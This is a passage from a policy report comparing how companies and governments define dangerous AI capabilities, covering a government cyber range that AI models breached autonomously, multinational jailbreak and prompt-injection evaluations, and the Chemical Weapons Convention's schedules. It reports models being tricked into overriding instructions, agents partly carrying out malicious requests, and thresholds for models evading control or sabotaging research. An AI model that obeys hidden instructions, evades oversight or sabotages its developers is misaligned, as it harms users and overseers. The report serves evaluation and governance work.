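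The two companies also use different baselines for uplift. OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision. For new weapons, Anthropic compares the model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Chatbots improved greatly between those dates, so the same model would show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline. But both companies fix the year, so their baselines do not rise with each new model.

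California's definition depends on the quality of the help, not the skill of the person receiving it. A model that gave expert-level advice to an expert could satisfy that part of the definition even if the expert gained little from it. The law would still require a material contribution to a very large harm.

Even the lists of weapons differ slightly. The EU and California cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only those two.

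### Cyberattacks

| Text | Who carries out the attack | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model, or a person using it | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model alone | It builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
| Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold |
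| Google DeepMind | A person using the model | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| EU code | Either | The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by greatly lowering the barriers for attackers |
| California | The model, without meaningful human oversight | A cyberattack contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
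| China's national framework | Either | People misuse AI for cyberattacks; no level of ability |

OpenAI's Critical threshold and California's threshold both concern a model acting largely alone, but OpenAI's is based on how difficult an attack the model can manage, while California's is based on how much harm would follow. A model might break into a very well-defended network that controls nothing important, or cause enormous damage through a simple attack on a neglected one.

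California's wording also leaves out a common scenario. If a criminal gang directs a model at every step of an attack on a hospital, the model is acting under human oversight, so that part of the law does not apply. Google DeepMind's threshold does cover such an attack, because it is based on how much the model adds to what attackers can do.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It reserves the policy that sets its thresholds for the most severe harms and deals with other risks, including cyberattacks, through its usage policy and research. A government that wanted to build a common cyber threshold from existing company definitions would therefore have no definition to use from one of the leading developers.

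### Automated research and loss of control

| Text | What counts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
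| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |
| Anthropic, sabotage | People rely heavily on a system that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
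| EU code | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| California | A model evades the control of its developer or user and contributes to harm above the law's limits |
| China's national framework | AI escapes human control; no level of ability |

Companies come closest to using numerical thresholds in this area, but their numbers are far apart. Anthropic illustrates its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, with a baseline year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, which in Anthropic's example would be an improvement of about 59,000-fold (9⁵) in a year. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure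 progress differently, but a model could easily cross Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use the system. The same model might fall below it while answering customers' questions and cross it once the company lets it help train its successor. To determine whether a model crosses the threshold, a laboratory would have to know what access the model has and how much its developers rely on it, as well as testing it.

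None of the government texts sets a threshold based on the pace of AI research. The EU code comes closest to the companies because it mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models as a possible source of loss of control.

### What has to follow

The texts differ even more over what a developer must do once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for security controls when a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, and for safeguards against misuse before public release. A High rating for self-improvement calls only for security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for the Critical level. The framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified them.

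Anthropic separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" at each threshold that the model will not greatly increase the chance of catastrophe. It plans to meet that standard for known chemical and biological weapons, but will not promise to meet it at every threshold whatever its competitors do. It reasons that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

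The Shanghai framework is stricter on paper because it calls for suspending development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line. Signatories of the EU code may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not forbid them from releasing a model that crosses one of their own thresholds.

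OpenAI and the EU code also consider safeguards at different stages. OpenAI's thresholds concern what the model can do, so better safeguards do not lower its rating, though they can justify a release. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions, its new model Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the EU code, such a figure could help a developer argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, even though the model could still do just as much for someone who got past the refusals.

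### The Zero Energy test

The Zero Energy test by Britain's AI Security Institute provides a real result to which these definitions can be applied. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the institute built the network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate Windows domains for the corporate, management and research departments, with endpoint protection and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no login details. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of that department's Windows systems.

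Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

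Besides running known hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This behaviour, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges, is the strongest evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar defences.

Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. Besides the missing defenders and the disabled safeguards, Zorz notes that the institute had switched off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The setup error, in a router, let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

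The lack of internet access may also have limited the models' results, and better software tools, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved them. Thesis9 quotes the institute as describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Which thresholds the result would cross

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the only one the result comes close to settling. OpenAI says a model can meet it in two ways. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them unaided, which a test on a single simulated network cannot show. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The British institute thinks its results support a Critical rating on the second criterion, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched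 the model in November.

The case for "novel" is good because the models did original research. "End-to-end" is more doubtful because the router error let them skip part of the break-in. "Hardened" is open to interpretation. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra separately, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two sets of testers used different targets, so both may be right. But OpenAI's definition does not specify which protections a target needs to count as hardened, so the same model could receive opposite ratings.

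The result does fit the gap between OpenAI's High and Critical levels. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while a suspected Critical model solved it every time. The range is therefore at least a plausible way to tell the two levels apart, although three models are too few to confirm it.

The same result would not cross any of Anthropic's current thresholds. Breaking into a network is neither weapons production nor automated research, and the sabotage threshold depends on how much people rely on the system. Whether the result would meet Google DeepMind's definition is unclear, because that definition requires an estimate of how much harm the model would add if attackers used it, and the British testers did not measure how much the models could help a human.

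The EU code would require a signatory to assess the risk, because an unaided break-in for $168 is evidence of lower barriers for attackers. The developer's own risk tiers would determine whether the model belonged in an unacceptable one. The models' lack of human supervision fits the conduct described in California's law, but the attack was simulated and had no victims. Somebody would have to show a foreseeable and material risk that a similar attack would exceed the law's thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage. The result would fall within an area of risk that China's national framework recognises, and its grade would depend partly on where and how widely people used the model.

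The level of ability is much clearer under the invented definition that Government A used earlier: success in at least half of runs within 48 hours and $5,000. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 50 per cent and its runs were independent, the chance of it succeeding in all 12 would be about 1 in 4,100. Its median time and cost are also far below the limits. GPT-6 Astra passes more narrowly. Its median time is 42.6 hours, so at least six of its 11 completed runs finished within 48 hours.

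A higher threshold would need more runs. If a government set the threshold at 90 per cent, a model with exactly that success rate would still succeed in all 12 runs about 28 per cent of the time, so 12 successes could not show that a model was above the threshold.

Even so, neither model strictly meets Government A's definition. The institute ran each model 12 times instead of 100, used a network without the latest updates, and did not give the models an employee's account to start from. Because the definition is so exact, governments can at least see what another test would have to change.

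### Closer in some areas, further apart in others

Revisions in 2025 and 2026 brought some definitions closer together. New York moved towards California's law, and both the EU code and California made company frameworks part of regulation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons now concern nearly the same kind of person. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear development by moderately resourced state programmes, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Its July 2026 policy, however, has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, the same pair that OpenAI tracks.

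Anthropic, however, deliberately keeps its definition of "catastrophic risk" separate from California's. It uses the term in its ordinary sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers the statutory definition in another document. An incident that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under Californian law but far less severe than the harms Anthropic's policy is meant for.

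The companies moved further apart on what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy such a model only after putting specified safeguards in place and checking that the model needed no more. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach with the strong arguments and public reports it uses now. OpenAI's 2025 framework still tied required safeguards to a model's rating. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could use it internally.

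Anthropic's experience with automated research suggests why fixed rules became harder to keep. In March 2025 it split its threshold for such research in two, one for automating entry-level research and the other for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026 it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that its precautions would not depend on that judgement alone. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the current version has a single threshold for automated research.

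## What have government testing institutes agreed on?

Government testing institutes have agreed on much of how to test an AI model and report the results, but not on which results are dangerous. They cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call's signatories want this network to help make methods and results more comparable. The network's members have tested models together three times since 2024. In July 2026 they published their first guidance for evaluators, which does not cover how to interpret a result.

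### Ten members, without China

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026. China and India are not members, although India has set up a similar institute, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

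The US was the network's first chair. A 2024 fact sheet on the launch from the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the members' four priorities: safety research, better testing, information sharing and "common approaches such as interpreting tests of advanced AI systems". The members also listed six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility, but set no limit on acceptable risk.

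In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members adopted its current name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes the network's purpose as building internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. It presents public trust as vital to the adoption of AI, and does not mention interpreting tests.

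### What the joint tests found

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used their joint tests to improve evaluation methods, not to judge particular models. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), they warned against treating the second exercise's results as a sign that any system was "unsafe or appropriate for release".

| Exercise | Models | Tasks and languages | Who ran the tests |
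|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages | US, Britain and Singapore; the US alone for general knowledge |
| Second, early 2025: safeguards | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, in up to ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin |
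| Second, early 2025: cyber | Mistral Large | Two cybersecurity benchmarks, with translations into Japanese and Korean | Britain |
| Third, published July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks with simulated tools, in nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Third, published July 2025: cyber | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking exercises | Britain, the EU and Australia |

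The first exercise gives the clearest comparison between institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported in *A Pilot Testing Exercise* that three teams gave the same Meta model the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's first test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the American team's. The teams exchanged code and output logs, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer from the text. After corrections, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2.

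On reading comprehension, the gap came instead from how the teams instructed the model. The US scored it at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. If the three countries had agreed beforehand that a score of 80 was dangerous, only the US would have reported that the model had reached it. Institutes therefore need to agree on how hard to try to draw out a good performance, as well as on the questions.

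The second exercise showed that graders could disagree about the same answer. Testers asked the models for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, or tried to trick them into ignoring their instructions. An AI model graded the responses, and then people from the institutes graded them. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the AI grader and the humans disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses and 15 per cent of those in Telugu, a language of southern India. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, people judged 81 unacceptable, and the AI grader flagged only 41 of those. A common mistake was to accept a response because it opened with a warning, even though harmful help followed.

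People also disagreed with one another. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a "rogue agent" might disable copyright enforcement. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to act on, but the French annotator did not. When a model accidentally repeated a password, the Chinese-language evaluator counted a successful attack, but the English-language evaluator did not. The Canadian team noted that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016.

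These disagreements explain only a small part of the differences between languages. In more than 80 per cent of cases where an English response and its counterpart in another language received different grades, the model had given a different answer. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, so a laboratory that tested only in English would have greatly underestimated that weakness.

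The third exercise covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains that agents need different tests because a tester who checks only the final answer can miss what the system did to reach it. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that, on fraud and data leaks, one model behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent.

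Grading agents proved harder than grading conversations. One AI grader disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other in 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language. For example, some agents began to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The human graders failed these agents for partly complying, while some AI graders passed them because they had not finished carrying out the request. Members also had to discuss whether certain tasks, such as sending someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, were harmful.

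Even an undisputed score could mislead, and two governments could draw opposite conclusions from it about a model's safety. When testers hid malicious instructions in harmless tasks, the models resisted them better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

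In the cyber part of the exercise, the choice of benchmark affected the results most. One model succeeded in about two-thirds of attempts on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks, but in only about a tenth on Cybench, a harder set of 40. A threshold of "half of all attempts" would be meaningless unless governments also named the benchmark. Doubling the amount of text a model could process during each attempt made almost no difference.

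The testers also found faults in the tests. When they searched the logs, they found signs of technical problems, such as unavailable files, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one exercise misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Errors like these could make a model look less capable than it is, so a government can't rely on a low score unless someone has read the logs.

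### Points of consensus and open questions

In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus and five open questions, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should:

- state the purpose of an evaluation before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance, and set up the test accordingly
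- check for errors, for instance by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and make test conditions realistic
- consider different languages and cultures.

The open questions were what evaluators should prioritise, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, and whether evaluations should use risk models. A risk model describes how the measured ability could lead to real-world harm. For a cyber test, it would supply the estimates about attackers and victims that a risk threshold needs. Without one, evaluators can use scores to tell which AI model is better at hacking, but not how much damage either is likely to cause.

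The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members returned to three of the five questions when they met in Seoul in July. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold sensitive details, such as test data on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. That policy would make the tests most relevant to dangerous capabilities the hardest for outsiders to check.

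France's institute recommended that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. Evaluators who follow this advice must set something like a threshold in advance, but each could set a different one. The members did not publish a paper on risk models.

### The guidance of July 2026

At the same meeting, the network launched *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators, which test models for governments and businesses. It covers existing tests that software can score, both multiple-choice and open-ended.

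The network says evaluators should first decide why they are running a test, then write a precise working definition of what they want to measure. "Cyber ability" would be too loose, because it could mean knowing about software flaws, finding them or exploiting them. Evaluators should also list what the definition leaves out and measure any component skills separately.

The next step is to check validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test. A multiple-choice exam on computer security might measure knowledge well but be a poor predictor of whether a model can break into a network. Evaluators should also check whether a test has become too easy to separate the best models, and whether a model might have seen the questions in training. The EU's code of practice already requires developers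 to demonstrate the internal validity, external validity and reproducibility of their evaluations.

The advice on elicitation is the most detailed. Evaluators may adjust prompts and settings to improve a model's performance, but they should not do this on the questions they use for the final score, because they may find a prompt that happens to suit those questions and overestimate the model's ability. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. Evaluators should record every change and state whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and why.

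They should also explain how they combine repeated attempts, because this can change a score greatly. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on any single attempt has an average score of 30 per cent. If the evaluator gives the same model ten independent attempts at each task and counts the task as solved when at least one succeeds, a method called pass@10, the expected score is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

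To make results comparable, the network says evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also give every model the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Under this guidance, the three institutes in the 2024 reading test could still have chosen different prompts and reported different scores, but readers would have known why the scores differed.

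### Common terms

The guidance ends with a glossary, which defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model" and a measurement construct as "an abstract concept not directly measurable", such as mathematical reasoning. Capability elicitation is defined as "experiments designed to unlock or enhance a model's ability after it has been trained", and the network adds that evaluators need not always look for the model's upper limit. The glossary has no entry for risk, threshold or dangerous capability.

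Even the basic term "evaluation" has no settled meaning. The network uses it for a single set of tasks, but notes in a footnote that others often call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. Two institutes that each promise to run "one evaluation" could therefore be promising very different amounts of work.

The American document on which the guidance builds, NIST AI 800-2, also uses some different terms, such as "performance optimisation" for capability elicitation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute within NIST, sought comments on a first draft until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and says that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. The network took three design principles from the draft: results should be comparable,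 tests should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs.

The draft focuses on what models can do, although many of the practices it describes also apply to other properties, such as robustness, as NIST noted. Princeton University researchers argued in their comments on the draft that this focus was too narrow, because accuracy is not enough without reliability. Their objection also applies to dangerous capabilities, since a threshold has to state how often a model must succeed.

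The International AI Safety Report also gives governments a common vocabulary. More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations support it, according to the *Five-step roadmap*. Its backing is much broader than the network's membership. One of its terms is the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI changes so fast that its risks are hard to assess. The report also finds that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. If so, governments that agreed on a test would still have to be cautious about treating its score as a measure of danger.

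### What the guidance leaves out

The network excludes the interpretation of results from the guidance's scope. It also excludes the design of new tests and several types of evaluation:

- agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks
- tests of safeguards, in which people try to get round a model's restrictions
- human uplift studies
- propensity evaluations
- assessments that need an expert to judge whether a model works at a professional level
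- open-world evaluations, a newer approach that the network describes as an emerging field.

Most of the capabilities that governments worry about need one of these types of test. Government A's hypothetical definition, in which a model takes over a company's network on its own, requires an agentic evaluation, as did the real Zero Energy test. Government B's definition requires an uplift study, because it measures how much faster a criminal works with a model. The Seoul ministers' two examples also need different types of test, because helping someone make a biological weapon is a matter of uplift, while evading human oversight is partly a matter of propensity.

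The network started with automated tests because it expects them to be among the first that new evaluators run, and because they are comparatively easy to repeat on many models. Many of the practices also apply to agents, and the network points readers to other guides on agentic and uplift studies. Its members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance, which would bring them closer to the tests that Governments A and B need.

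The exclusion of interpretation is different, because better tests will not make up for it. The network does help readers understand a score by recommending that testers report uncertainty and compare models with people, so that readers know whether 10 per cent is a strong or weak performance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) therefore fairly describes the practices as making results easier to interpret, while also noting that interpretation is out of scope. But a government that knows a model beats most human hackers still has to decide whether to restrict it.

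This division of labour is reasonable because scientists can measure an ability, but how much risk a society should accept is a political decision, and testing institutes have no mandate to make it for everyone. But politicians have not made it either, since ministers let their work on thresholds lapse after the Seoul summit.

### Why "safety" became "measurement"

Some observers saw the network's new name as a retreat. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, presented it as part of a trend. Earlier that year, Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and the American one had become CAISI.

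The network's stated aims changed too. In 2024 the members wanted a "common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". By the end of 2025 they emphasised measurement, trust and adoption. The guidance that followed covered capabilities but not the harm those capabilities might cause.

In practice, the change was smaller than the two names suggest. The members had focused on methods from the start, and their first joint test, under the old name, included school mathematics. The main loss was their founding aim of interpreting tests together.

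The other reading is that the change kept the United States in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains American participation as a way to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and does not list safety among these aims. Keller, Steed and Bergman of CAISI describe their institute's field as "measurement science", so the new name suits the American institute well.

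The US record fits this reading, as the country was more active in setting out how to measure AI than in the joint tests of harmful behaviour. It helped analyse the cyber results in the second joint test, but the full reports on that exercise's multilingual tests and on the third exercise do not list it as a participant, though the third exercise used American software for one of its cyber benchmarks. The US then hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the new name, and wrote the draft that the July guidance builds on.

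This evidence is indirect, and neither the British nor the American announcement gives continued US membership as a reason for the change. Both readings may be right, because the members could have narrowed their purpose to keep the US. If they did, they kept the country where many of the leading developers are based. But as long as the US treats the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence, China is unlikely to join.

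## How did states agree which chemicals count as weapons?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by the chemical's intended use. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, only determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may routinely check. States could therefore ban every chemical weapon without first agreeing on every chemical that might become one.

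### A ban by purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty, publishes the treaty's definitions on its website. A toxic chemical is one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical, or a precursor to it, is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

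The wording on quantity matters because nobody can inspect a government's intentions. A government may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, but if it held a hundred tonnes, the amount alone would be enough to reject that explanation.

The criterion covers chemicals that are on no list, including those not yet invented. Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon at Ypres in 1915, is not on any schedule, and industry uses it every day. An army that released it against soldiers today would still be using a chemical weapon. If the schedules were the whole definition, a government could escape the ban by choosing an unlisted chemical.

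Inspectors, however, could not work from the criterion alone, because they cannot visit every site in the world that handles toxic chemicals. Kenyon's 2000 history, *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, explains that negotiators had to single out particular chemicals to make verification practical. They also made clear that these lists, called schedules, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", in the words of the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*.

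### What puts a chemical on a schedule

| Schedule | Reasons for listing a chemical | Peaceful use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has a history as a chemical weapon, or poses a high risk, for example because it closely resembles a listed chemical | Little or none |
| 2 | It poses a significant risk, as a possible weapon or as an important ingredient of one | Some, but not in large commercial quantities |
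| 3 | It has a history as a chemical weapon, or poses a risk as a possible weapon or ingredient | Industry may make it in large quantities |

The schedules reflect how widely industry uses a chemical as well as how deadly it is. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because chemical companies make so much of it. If it were on Schedule 1, each country would have to cut production to a tonne a year.

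The criteria for assigning chemicals to schedules are loose. They give no figure for toxicity, and states only have to take them into account. The schedules differ partly by a single verb: the properties of a Schedule 1 chemical "would" enable its use as a weapon, those of a Schedule 2 chemical "could", and those of a Schedule 3 chemical "might". Two experts could easily disagree about where a new chemical belongs.

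Most of the 47 entries give a registry number or a precise description, so two laboratories that identify the same chemical will agree on whether it is listed. Some entries describe families of chemicals, including members nobody has made. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty.

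### The quantities

The limits in the table come from the Verification Annex, the part of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* that sets out the inspection rules. All are amounts per year.

| Chemicals | What counts | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, at a country's main facility or its one extra facility for protective work | Production | Any amount | Any amount |
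| Schedule 1, at other research, medical or pharmaceutical sites | Production | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, part A, the one chemical marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, other toxic chemicals | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B, precursors | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
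| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Production, all such chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A country may also never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A company may exceed the other limits as long as its government declares the site and admits inspectors.

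Suppose a plant uses 990 kilograms a year of a Schedule 2 precursor to make a legal product. Nobody has to declare it, because the limit is one tonne. The next year it uses 1,010 kilograms, and the government must report the plant's address, its main activities, how much of the chemical it used and for what. The rule covers the previous three calendar years, so the government must keep declaring the plant for three more years even if its use falls back to 990 kilograms. Routine inspections apply only if the plant uses more than ten tonnes. Inspectors can then arrive with 48 hours' notice and stay for up to 96 hours.

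The limits serve to allocate inspectors' limited time. The extra 20 kilograms did not make the plant noticeably more dangerous, and negotiators never claimed that it would. According to UK government (2025) guidance to companies, the declaration limits for Schedule 2 chemicals are a tenth of the inspection limits, so the OPCW learns of many plants long before they are large enough for routine inspection. The ban would apply if the owner meant even one of the original 990 kilograms for a weapon. Any member state that suspected this could demand a challenge inspection, which can take place anywhere on another member's territory, whatever the quantities.

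The treaty also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the limit is three plus 5 per cent of the number of sites the country has declared for them, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites could therefore receive at most eight inspections a year.

### The dispute over mixtures

Many products contain a little of a listed chemical, and the treaty generally exempts mixtures with a "low concentration" of it from declaration. Negotiators did not set a number for "low". The text reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the ease of recovering the chemical and its total weight as reasons to require a declaration anyway, but leaves the guidelines to a later meeting of the member states.

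In 2000 the members agreed on a cut-off of 30 per cent for Schedule 3 and for the precursors in Schedule 2. They could not agree on one for the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2, and in the meantime governments applied their own. Suppose a company processes five tonnes a year of a product containing 8 per cent of such a chemical. That is 400 kilograms of the chemical, well above the declaration limit of 100. A country that ignored mixtures below 30 per cent would not declare the site, but one with a 1 per cent cut-off would. Companies in the stricter country had to do paperwork that their foreign competitors avoided.

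The members did not adopt guidelines for part A until December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect. Until then, countries had been counting different things, even though they had a binding treaty, an agreed list and an agreed weight. The guidelines use cut-offs of 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the total amount.

### Twenty-four years in Geneva

The disarmament conference in Geneva took up chemical and biological weapons in 1968. Between 1972 and 1978, delegations submitted about 60 working papers on chemical weapons, including draft treaties from Japan, Britain, and the Soviet Union and its allies. The main obstacle was inspection, which Western governments demanded and the Soviet bloc rejected as a cover for spying.

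From 1976 to 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union, which held the largest stocks of chemical weapons, held private talks. The talks ended without the joint proposal the two countries had promised, but Kenyon credits them with settling many of the later treaty's main provisions. The two governments agreed on declarations, controls on precursors, a technical secretariat, a ten-year period for destroying weapons, and the single small facility for the most dangerous chemicals. They also accepted challenge inspections, but only voluntary ones.

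*The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, dates another understanding to 1979 and 1980. The delegations informally accepted that the ban should be comprehensive, covering development, production, stockpiling and transfer. They then worked on the details for twelve more years before signing the convention.

In April 1984 US Vice President George Bush presented a full draft treaty. The Soviet Union dismissed it at once, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, but it became the basis for discussion. Delegations recorded agreed wording in a "rolling text", with rival proposals in square brackets and reservations in footnotes. The work had become more urgent because the UN had just confirmed that lethal chemicals were being used in the Iran-Iraq war.

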